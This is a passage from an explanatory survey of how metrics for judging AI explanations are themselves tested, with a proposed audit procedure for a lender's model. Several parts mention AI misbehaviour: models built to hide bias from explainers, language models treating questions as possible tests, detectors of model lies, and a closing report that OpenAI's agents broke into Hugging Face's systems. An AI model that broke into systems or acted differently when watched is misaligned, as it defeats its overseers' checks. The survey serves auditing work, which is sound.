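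- Multi-hop reasoning used 200 questions that take several steps, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. One copy learned that Khan had seven children and the other that he had eleven.

The main experiments, on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, put the new facts in the prompt and used explanations written to match them. Most of the seven metrics alter the reasoning a model writes before its answer and measure how much its confidence in the answer changes. Early Answering cuts off part of the reasoning, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes swaps a word for its opposite. For these three metrics, a larger change counts as more faithful. For Paraphrasing, which rewords the reasoning, a smaller change counts as more faithful.

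Of the other three metrics, CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words matter for the answer and for the explanation. Simulatability checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer. Counterfactual Edits inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word.

Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen and then for Gemma:

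| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early Answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |
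| Simulatability | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Counterfactual Edits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

These figures come from the first version of the paper, which concluded that every metric often failed to beat chance. Paraphrasing scored above 0.5 all eight times, but only five of those results were statistically significant. A revised version later in 2025 reached the milder conclusion that performance varied by task and model, with Filler Tokens doing best overall.

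### Scores near zero

The zeros at the bottom of the table mostly reflect ties, because the formula counts a pair as a success only if the true explanation scores strictly higher. A metric that passed or failed each explanation by a fair coin toss would therefore score 0.25.

It makes sense that Simulatability scores correct and false explanations equally, because the other model can infer that the answer is no whether the explanation names Berlin or London. Counterfactual Edits probably could not have distinguished them either, because explanations written in advance won't mention a word inserted at random later. The results don't show that either metric scores false explanations higher than correct ones.

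Ties also complicate the finding that metrics work better when they measure the size of a change than when they only record whether the answer changed. Measuring the size raised the Filler Tokens score from 0.008 to 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen, but some of that improvement must come from breaking ties. Counting each tie as half a success would have made the comparison fairer.

### Did the edits work?

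The method assumes that both copies give the same answer, each for the intended reason. The first version of the paper doesn't report how often the copies agreed.

Even perfect agreement would prove little for object counting and multi-hop reasoning, because the edit doesn't change the answer in those tasks. A model that ignored the prompt and recalled the original dataset's figure of sixteen children for Khan would still answer yes, and both explanations would be false. Fact-checking gives stronger evidence, because the unedited model should answer yes, so an answer of no suggests that the edit had some effect.

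Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring how predictable each explanation was for the model. The true explanation should be more predictable. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but for analogy it was in fewer than half the pairs. The check is also weak evidence about reasoning, because the prompt already contains the new fact, so a sentence that repeats it will be predictable however the model reached its answer.

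CC-SHAP's 0.94, the best score in the table, comes from analogy, the task with the least successful edits. Analogy also allows scoring on only one copy, the one with changed capitals, because "Paris is a city in France" is true for both. The true explanation therefore always mentions cities and the false one always mentions capitals. A metric that rates one wording higher could score close to 1, or close to 0, whatever the model's reasoning. That might be why CC-SHAP scored 0.94 on Gemma and 0.32 on Qwen. Test B guards against this by requiring that the higher-rated explanation switch when the model changes.

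Putting the facts in the prompt may also distort the scores. A true explanation repeats facts in the prompt, so replacing it with dots may change little. A false one contradicts the prompt, so replacing it may change more, and Filler Tokens would then score the false explanation higher. Paraphrasing gives higher scores for smaller changes, so it would have the opposite bias. Results from a larger, 72-billion-parameter Qwen model are consistent with this. On object counting, Paraphrasing scored 0.936 and Filler Tokens scored 0.084.

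The high scores on fact-checking were also fragile. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the Qwen experiments with MEMIT, which changes the network's parameters rather than the prompt, and separately with explanations the model wrote itself.

| Metric, fact-checking with Qwen | Facts in prompt | MEMIT | Model's own explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.475 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 | 0.484 | 0.504 |

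They nevertheless conclude that the editing method matters little, because the metrics' scores under the two methods had a correlation of 0.91 on fact-checking. Most of that correlation comes from Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits, whose scores are near zero under both methods. Without these two metrics, the correlation drops to about −0.37 for fact-checking and from 0.96 to about 0.15 for object counting. It stays high only for analogy.

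A more basic limit is that the edited copies give the same answer to only one question. If someone asks whether Berlin is the capital of France, one copy should answer yes and the other no. The bank's models m₁ and m₂ are much harder to separate because they agree on every applicant in the records. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* makes the related point that, in tests with constructed answers, what counts as a faithful explanation depends on the particular task.

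Another common test plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out the hint does not prove the reasoning unfaithful. They recommend also using other tools, including metrics that corrupt the reasoning, such as Filler Tokens. However, their own 2025 results give only weak support for trusting those metrics.

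### Explanations of an answer that flips

Researchers also continued to test word-by-word attributions. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, made small changes to a text until the classifier changed its answer. They replaced words with synonyms, altered characters, or changed details such as names and places. They then compared the explanations before and after with

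d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

where τ is the correlation between the two rankings of the words. Identical rankings give 0, unrelated ones 0.5 and reversed ones 1. Manna and Sett reason that a different answer must come from different reasoning, so a faithful explainer should give a high d. They call this a necessary test, which can expose a bad explainer but not certify a good one.

For film-review sentences with synonym changes, the classifier BERT gave these results:

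| Explainer | Adversarial sensitivity | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The plain gradient ranks last on sensitivity but beats two other methods on comprehensiveness. An explainer that ranked words at random would score about 0.5 on sensitivity, well above the plain gradient, so a high sensitivity score is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

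A low score isn't clear evidence of a problem either. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. Changing one word moves the total from +0.1 to −0.1, but every other word keeps its score and the classifier's reasoning stays the same. If an explainer reports each word's contribution to the total, the ranking will barely change and d will be near 0. If it instead reports each word's support for the predicted label, the sign of every other word will flip and d will be near 1. Both explanations describe the classifier correctly.

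The number of possible labels may explain part of the pattern in the results. With only two labels, evidence for one is evidence against the other, but with several labels the signs needn't all flip. Every explainer except the plain gradient scored lower on news articles, which had more than two possible topics. The test compares one model's explanations of two different answers, so it can't show whether an explainer would distinguish two models that give the same answer.

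### Controlling how many words remain

Comparisons between attribution methods can also go wrong simply because one method assigns higher attributions overall. Some newer versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rather than deleting words outright, treat each word's attribution, scaled between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping it (for sufficiency) or removing it (for comprehensiveness). Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher attributions keeps more words in the sufficiency test, so the model's output stays closer to the original whether or not the method chose the right words.

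On long film reviews with the language model Llama, the effect was large:

| Attribution method | Expected words kept | Sufficiency (higher is better here) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own. Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. If the target is 0.7, α is one half, and the scores become 0.9 and 0.5. The words' ranking by score stays the same, and each method keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

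After the correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both language models tested, as they should. Comprehensiveness improved much less, with random scores still beating three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. For short film-review sentences on one model, they beat all eight. Controlling the number of words makes the comparison fairer, but corrected comprehensiveness can still score an explanation that contains no information about the model higher than a real one.

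### Predicting answers to related questions

Simulatability failed in Zaman and Srivastava's test because it asked another model to predict an answer that both explanations already gave away. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask for predictions about different questions instead. A language model judges a patient, say, and explains its answer. Other language models, the predictors, then guess how it will judge a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

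NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so its normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues took the related questions from real data to avoid unnatural inputs. Each pair of cases differed in at most two features. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs from seven datasets, and averaged the results over five predictors.

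Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 36.5%. The average was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In about 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. But it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

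An NSG below 100% isn't always due to poor explanations, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this. Mayne and colleagues estimated that for one Qwen model, a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach only 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so randomness explains part of the shortfall but probably not most of it.

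A plausible explanation might also help even if it is false. To check this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, borrowed explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
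| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the borrowed explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. This may be because the models reason alike, so most of the borrowed explanations were roughly true, or because a sensible medical explanation helps the predictors even when it describes another model's reasoning. The experiment can't show which is the case, because nobody knows the models' real reasons.

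Mayne and colleagues also conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. That conclusion is stronger than their experiment supports. The other models had explained their own answers to a single question, and had not studied hundreds of the first model's answers. An outsider who had studied that many might write a better explanation than the first model did.

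### Models that agree on every related question

Like AXE, NSG uses only a model's answers, so it can't tell apart two models that give the same answers to the original question and all the related ones. If the models disagree on a few related questions, the 2δ limit on AXE's margins also applies to the predictors' accuracy.

For example, in the bank's records, a majority applicant from another district differs from a refused minority applicant in two features, ethnicity and district, so the pair would be allowed. "Refused because of ethnicity" and "refused because of district" both lead a predictor to expect the majority applicant to be accepted, and m₁ and m₂ both accept that applicant. Each explanation therefore gets a perfect score for both models.

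An explanation could get a perfect score without giving a reason. For example, it could list the model's answers to every case that differs from the original in one or two features, and a predictor could look them up.

Zaman and Srivastava's edited copies are easier to separate this way. If the related questions include whether Berlin is the capital of France, the explanation that names Berlin leads to a prediction of yes, and the one that names London leads to a prediction of no. If the edits worked, each prediction is correct for only one copy. Separating m₁ from m₂ would require an invented applicant, which Mayne and colleagues' method doesn't allow. A language model might also judge an invented applicant differently if the question looked like a test, and the researchers occasionally saw signs that models treated even questions taken from real data as possible tests.

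## How should a metric be tested before an auditor relies on it?

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a lender's neural network, so an auditor can't check a metric on the model under audit. Evidence that a metric works has to come from tests on other models, and each kind of test catches only some bad metrics.

| Test | A bad metric it can expose | A bad metric that can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
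| Agreement with other metrics | One that contradicts all the others | One that shares their flaw |
| Consistency from case to case | One whose rankings are mostly noise | One that ranks explainers alphabetically |
| Real against random explanations | One that detects nothing | One that accepts any feature correlated with the right one |
| Noise and disruption | One that ignores the model | One that off-data behaviour can fool |
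| Synthetic data with known answers | One that ranks a known wrong answer first | One that fails on correlated columns or altered models |
| Prediction-matched models | One that fails test A or test B | One that fails on rules the researchers left out |

### Agreement and consistency

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) scored four explanations of a classifier's verdict on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The sufficiency metric ranked LIME's explanation last, while another metric, the share of top words that must be deleted to change the verdict, ranked it first. The two metrics evidently measure different things, but the comparison can't show which one is right. Agreement between metrics isn't much better evidence, because the same noisy inputs can make several of them wrong at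 once.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology, where a questionnaire has to give consistent results before anyone can call it valid. They took a network that classifies small photographs and compared four explainers with an edge detector, which outlines shapes without consulting the network. A metric ranked the five heatmaps for each photograph, and the researchers measured how well the rankings agreed across photographs:

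α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means random ones. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

A low α isn't always a fault in the metric, because an explainer can do better on some photographs than on others, and then even a perfect metric would rank the explainers inconsistently. A more damaging finding is that the edge detector got the best score from one of the metrics. That metric deletes the pixels a heatmap marks as least relevant first, and rewards the heatmap if the network's confidence stays high.

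*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses two of these checks and treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. The newest results are for explanations of a model's uncertainty, which identify the features that make the model unsure. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) found that most of their eight metrics ranked methods consistently from case to case, but they concluded that no single metric was enough.

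### Real explanations against random ones

Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the score that Zaman and Srivastava used on edited language models. They paired the output of a real explainer with an explanation that gave every word a random score, and drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. With the classifier BERT, comprehensiveness ranked the real explanation higher in 76.7% of pairs on average, and sufficiency did so in 73.6%. A metric that only checks whether deleting the top word changes the classifier's prediction did so in 8.1%, mainly because the prediction rarely changes and the pair ends in a tie.

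The calculation assumes that the real explanation is the better one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption fails with probability at most ε, the estimate is off by at most ε. But nobody can measure ε for a neural network without a metric they already trust. The test is also probably somewhat circular, because one of the explainers scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the output, which is almost what comprehensiveness measures.

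*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) tested the newer, probabilistic versions of these metrics. Average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Unless ties were common, a score of 0.462 means random explanations scored better than real ones more often than the reverse. The amount of text kept may explain this, as it did in Huang and Chan's comparison.

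A single random explanation is also a noisy point of comparison. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, compare each explanation with its own reverse, in which the most important feature becomes the least important:

QGE = q(explanation) − q(reversed explanation)

In a test on a dataset with ten features, all 3,628,800 possible rankings of the features were scored. The quality gap estimate (QGE) ordered about 85% of pairs of rankings the same way as the original metric. Subtracting the average score of random explanations did as well only when the average included more than six of them.

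Comparing an explanation's score with its reverse's score would expose Fake-CAM, the heatmap that highlights every pixel but one. Its reverse also highlights every pixel but one, so the gap on Average Drop would be close to zero. The comparison wouldn't help when an altered model makes the metric score the wrong explanation higher. If sex and income are the only two features, each explanation is the other's reverse, so QGE doubles the difference between their scores and the same explanation still scores higher.

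### Noise and disruption

Nobody can verify a metric's scores without correct explanations to compare them with. MetaQuantus, the software presented in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023), therefore tests how the scores respond to changes in the input or the model. The scores should barely move after a minor change, which leaves the predicted class the same, and should move a lot after a disruptive one, which alters it. For each kind of change, MetaQuantus measures whether the scores and the rankings respond as they should, and it averages the four results into a number between 0 and 1.

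On ImageNet, a metric that deletes pixels in order of importance averaged 0.698, and Faithfulness Correlation averaged 0.480. A metric that gave every explanation the same score would be perfectly stable under minor changes but would fail both checks for disruptive ones. If identical scores count as full agreement, it would get 0.5, slightly more than Faithfulness Correlation.

The definition of a minor change also conflicts with test B. Suppose an explainer always names ethnicity. A good metric should give it a high score for m₁, which refuses applicants based on ethnicity, and a low score for m₂, which refuses them based on postal district. The two models agree on every applicant, so replacing one with the other counts as a minor change, and MetaQuantus would count the drop in score as a defect of the metric. The published experiments did not test this case, because their minor changes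 to a model adjusted each weight by only about 0.1%.

### Data and models with known answers

Chan and colleagues suggested that models simple enough to read, such as linear regressions, would be a better source of correct explanations. Researchers can also design the data so that each part's effect is measurable. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses artificial birds made of six parts, such as a beak and wings. A part's importance is how much the model's output drops when that part is removed. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is still within the training distribution.

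They used this framework to grade nine explainers, not metrics. On bird silhouettes, the best explainer's similarity to the correct answer was only 0.38 out of 1. On a table with three features, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and LIME scored 0.56. The gradient had an advantage on the table because each feature moves in steps of one hundredth and its true importance is the change in output when it falls by one step, which is very nearly the definition of a gradient.

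Researchers could use the same materials to test metrics by having each one score the known answer and a false one. The result would depend on how they defined the known answer, and a perturbation metric would have an unfair advantage if that definition relied on the same changes the metric makes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues caution that results from synthetic data should complement, not replace, tests on real applications.

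Prediction-matched models with single-feature rules avoid most of this ambiguity. They are also the only design that lets researchers hold predictions fixed and see whether the best-scoring explanation changes with the model. But researchers have so far tried few rules and few kinds of manipulation.

### A test procedure

A fuller test would combine these designs. A researcher could proceed as follows for each dataset:

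1. Record the metric's settings, and the score at which it accepts an explanation, before running anything.
2. For test A, build a biased model and several altered versions. Some should hide from LIME or SHAP, and at least one should contain a detector trained on the metric's own artificial inputs. Count the real cases on which the versions disagree.
3. For test B, build one model that reads column X₁ and another that reads X₂. Repeat this with columns that match in 50%, 75%, 95%, 99% and 100% of rows.
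4. Add models that combine features or apply different rules to different people.
5. For every model, score the true explanation, a false one that names a close substitute, a false one that names an unrelated feature, and an answer-encoding one that picks a convenient feature for each case.
6. Report how many false explanations the metric accepted and how many true ones it rejected, with a margin of error for each.

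Step 2 includes the original biased model because the test by Rawal and colleagues lacked that comparison.

The 100% setting in step 3 checks the software. A metric that uses only stored predictions must give both models the same scores at that setting. If it appears to pass test B, it is using other information by mistake. The 99% setting needs a large sample, because 200 rows have a 13% chance of including none in which the columns differ.

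Steps 1 and 6 matter because an auditor often has only one explanation and must accept or reject it. That requires a cut-off score, and showing that a metric ranks true explanations above false ones isn't enough to set one. In the tests on manipulated models, an AXE cut-off of 0.93 would have separated true explanations from false ones without error. For the bank that judges younger applicants by late payments and older ones by debt, the same cut-off would reject the true explanations, which score about 0.90, and accept those that name a convenient random column, which score 0.97.

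Both error rates are necessary because either can look good alone, as the swapping metric's rejection rate did on Azzolin and colleagues' digit graphs.

### How many trials are enough

AXE passed all ten published tests on manipulated models. If a metric fails with probability p and the trials are independent, ten passes in a row have probability (1 − p)¹⁰. The upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, is the value that makes this probability 5%:

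p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten passes are therefore compatible with a metric that fails about one time in four. The same calculation gives the number of trials a stronger claim would need:

| Independent trials | Failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 63% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 29 | 0 | 10% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The ten trials shared three datasets, so they weren't independent. If models that share a dataset always pass or fail together, there were effectively three trials, and the limit is 63%. Scoring more rows of the same dataset makes each trial more precise but doesn't add trials.

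The counts alone don't prove that AXE is better than PGI. PGI failed on three models and AXE on none, so they differed on only three. If each metric were equally likely to be the one that passed, AXE would pass all three by chance one time in eight. AXE's wide margins are better evidence than its number of passes.

Running more trials of the same manipulations doesn't show whether a metric can detect others. In a related task, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5. With the most data and full access to the models, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on other kinds. A metric's developers should therefore let somebody else design some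 of the manipulated models.

### Choosing the settings after seeing the results

Tomsett and colleagues found that changing how the metric replaced deleted pixels could change which explainer ranked first. Gradient times input ranked first when they used the dataset's average colour, but SHAP did when they used random colours.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, turned this into a deliberate attack. Their metric deletes an image's pixels in order of importance and adds up the classifier's remaining confidence, so lower is better. They listed three block sizes for deletion, three ways of replacing pixels, and the choice of whether to rescale the attributions, all common in published work. That makes 18 combinations. They then searched for the one that most favoured a chosen explainer over its rivals. For a collection of chest X-rays, they could make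 any of the three explainers win:

| Explainer the settings should favour | LRP | Plain gradient | Kernel SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Scores can only be meaningfully compared within a row, because smaller blocks mean more steps and a larger total. The attack doesn't always succeed. On ImageNet, the plain gradient scored best in all four rows.

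The attack does not change the classifier or the explanations. A lender could attack AXE in the same way by choosing the number of neighbours, the number of top features or the units of each column.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Across their four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41, where lower is better. The ranks varied so much between settings that the gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP means little. Whoever chooses the settings could also tilt the average by including several near-copies of a favourable one. Averaging also doesn't help if every setting produces inputs that an altered model can recognise.

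A simpler protection is for the auditor to fix the settings and deposit them with a third party before the lender submits its explanations. The lender then can't choose the settings or optimise its explanations for them.

### Evaluation cards

Users of a metric can only avoid its weaknesses if they know about them. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys of the field and found that researchers often introduce metrics without saying what property they measure or when the results are valid. They propose that every new metric come with a standard card, much like the model cards that describe a model's performance. The card asks for:

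- the property the metric is meant to measure
- the assumptions it makes
- the evidence that it works
- how an explainer could get a high score without deserving it
- known cases of failure
- related metrics, and what to do when they disagree

They fill in an example card for the deletion metric. Its entry on the risk of gaming describes an explainer that picks pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so the model's confidence falls for the wrong reason. Its entry on known failures lists correlated features.

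The example also treats a high score as good, although the metric it names, the area under the confidence curve, is better when low. Such cards should prevent this mistake. The template has no field for whether high or low scores are better, and adding one would be easy.

A card for AXE could list perfectly matched columns as a known failure, and choosing a convenient feature for each case as a way to game the metric. The scheme is weak because a metric's own authors fill in the card, and they may not know how the metric fails or may not want to look for failures. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that reviewers check whether the important fields contain enough detail. Results from a fixed test procedure would be harder to leave vague.

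### What each level of access can settle

What an auditor can conclude also depends on how much of the lender's system the auditor can see:

| Access | What the auditor may conclude | What this assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored predictions | Whether a named feature is enough to recover the decisions | The records are genuine and complete |
| Free queries | How the output responds when chosen inputs change | The model treats test inputs like real ones |
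| Weights and activations | Which inputs the model uses in calculating a real decision | The auditor can interpret the calculation, and the lender uses these weights |
| Retraining | How often the same training recipe leads to the same reasons, and whether a metric works on this kind of data | The new models resemble the lender's |

Stored predictions are enough to reject some explanations. For example, if the bank refused some low earners and accepted others with the same income, income alone didn't determine its decisions. But stored predictions can't settle test B when ethnicity and district always match.

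Those conclusions also depend on the lender providing real predictions. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained detectors on small classifiers with five inputs and varied what the detectors could see. With only the yes-or-no prediction, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is no better than chance. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the network's last hidden layer added 0.06 and its first hidden layer added 0.05. The detector was still weak, and the experiment tested false answers rather than false explanations. But it shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that a table of predictions is genuine.

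An auditor who can query the model freely can tell m₁ from m₂ by inventing an applicant whose ethnicity and district don't match, but can't tell m₂ from the mixed program. Sending the invented application through the bank's ordinary website wouldn't help, because the program's behavior depends on the mismatch, not on whether the application is part of an audit.

An auditor who has the weights, or the code of a simple program, can settle this case too. The mixed program first checks whether the columns match and then passes on one of them. The auditor can hold the result of the check at "match", which is the result for every real applicant, and change only the value of ethnicity that the program passes on. If the decision changes, ethnicity determined it. Changing ethnicity at the input wouldn't work, because that would also change the result of the check.

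Doing the same in a large neural network would require finding the activations that do the checking and the ones that carry ethnicity. Ethnicity and district always occur together in real records, so the auditor couldn't use those records to tell them apart and would have to trace each column forward from the input. Even then, someone would have to decide whether reading the district to make a check, as the mixed program does, counts as relying on it.

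An auditor who can train models on the lender's data can build some that use only ethnicity and some that use only district, then run the whole test procedure on them. This shows whether the metric works with the lender's columns and correlations. Retraining the lender's own model without ethnicity proves little, because the model can use district instead. If the lender recorded every source of randomness, the auditor can also repeat the original training and check that it produces the weights in use, which would expose a detector added after training.

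An audit doesn't always need more access to the model. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups, access to its internals reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the estimating model was large enough. An auditor can measure a difference in outcomes from the outputs alone, but may not be able to tell from them why the model made a decision.

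Auditors may not even be able to query a model freely. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, only three outside researchers investigated, for six days, and they could not query the main model involved.
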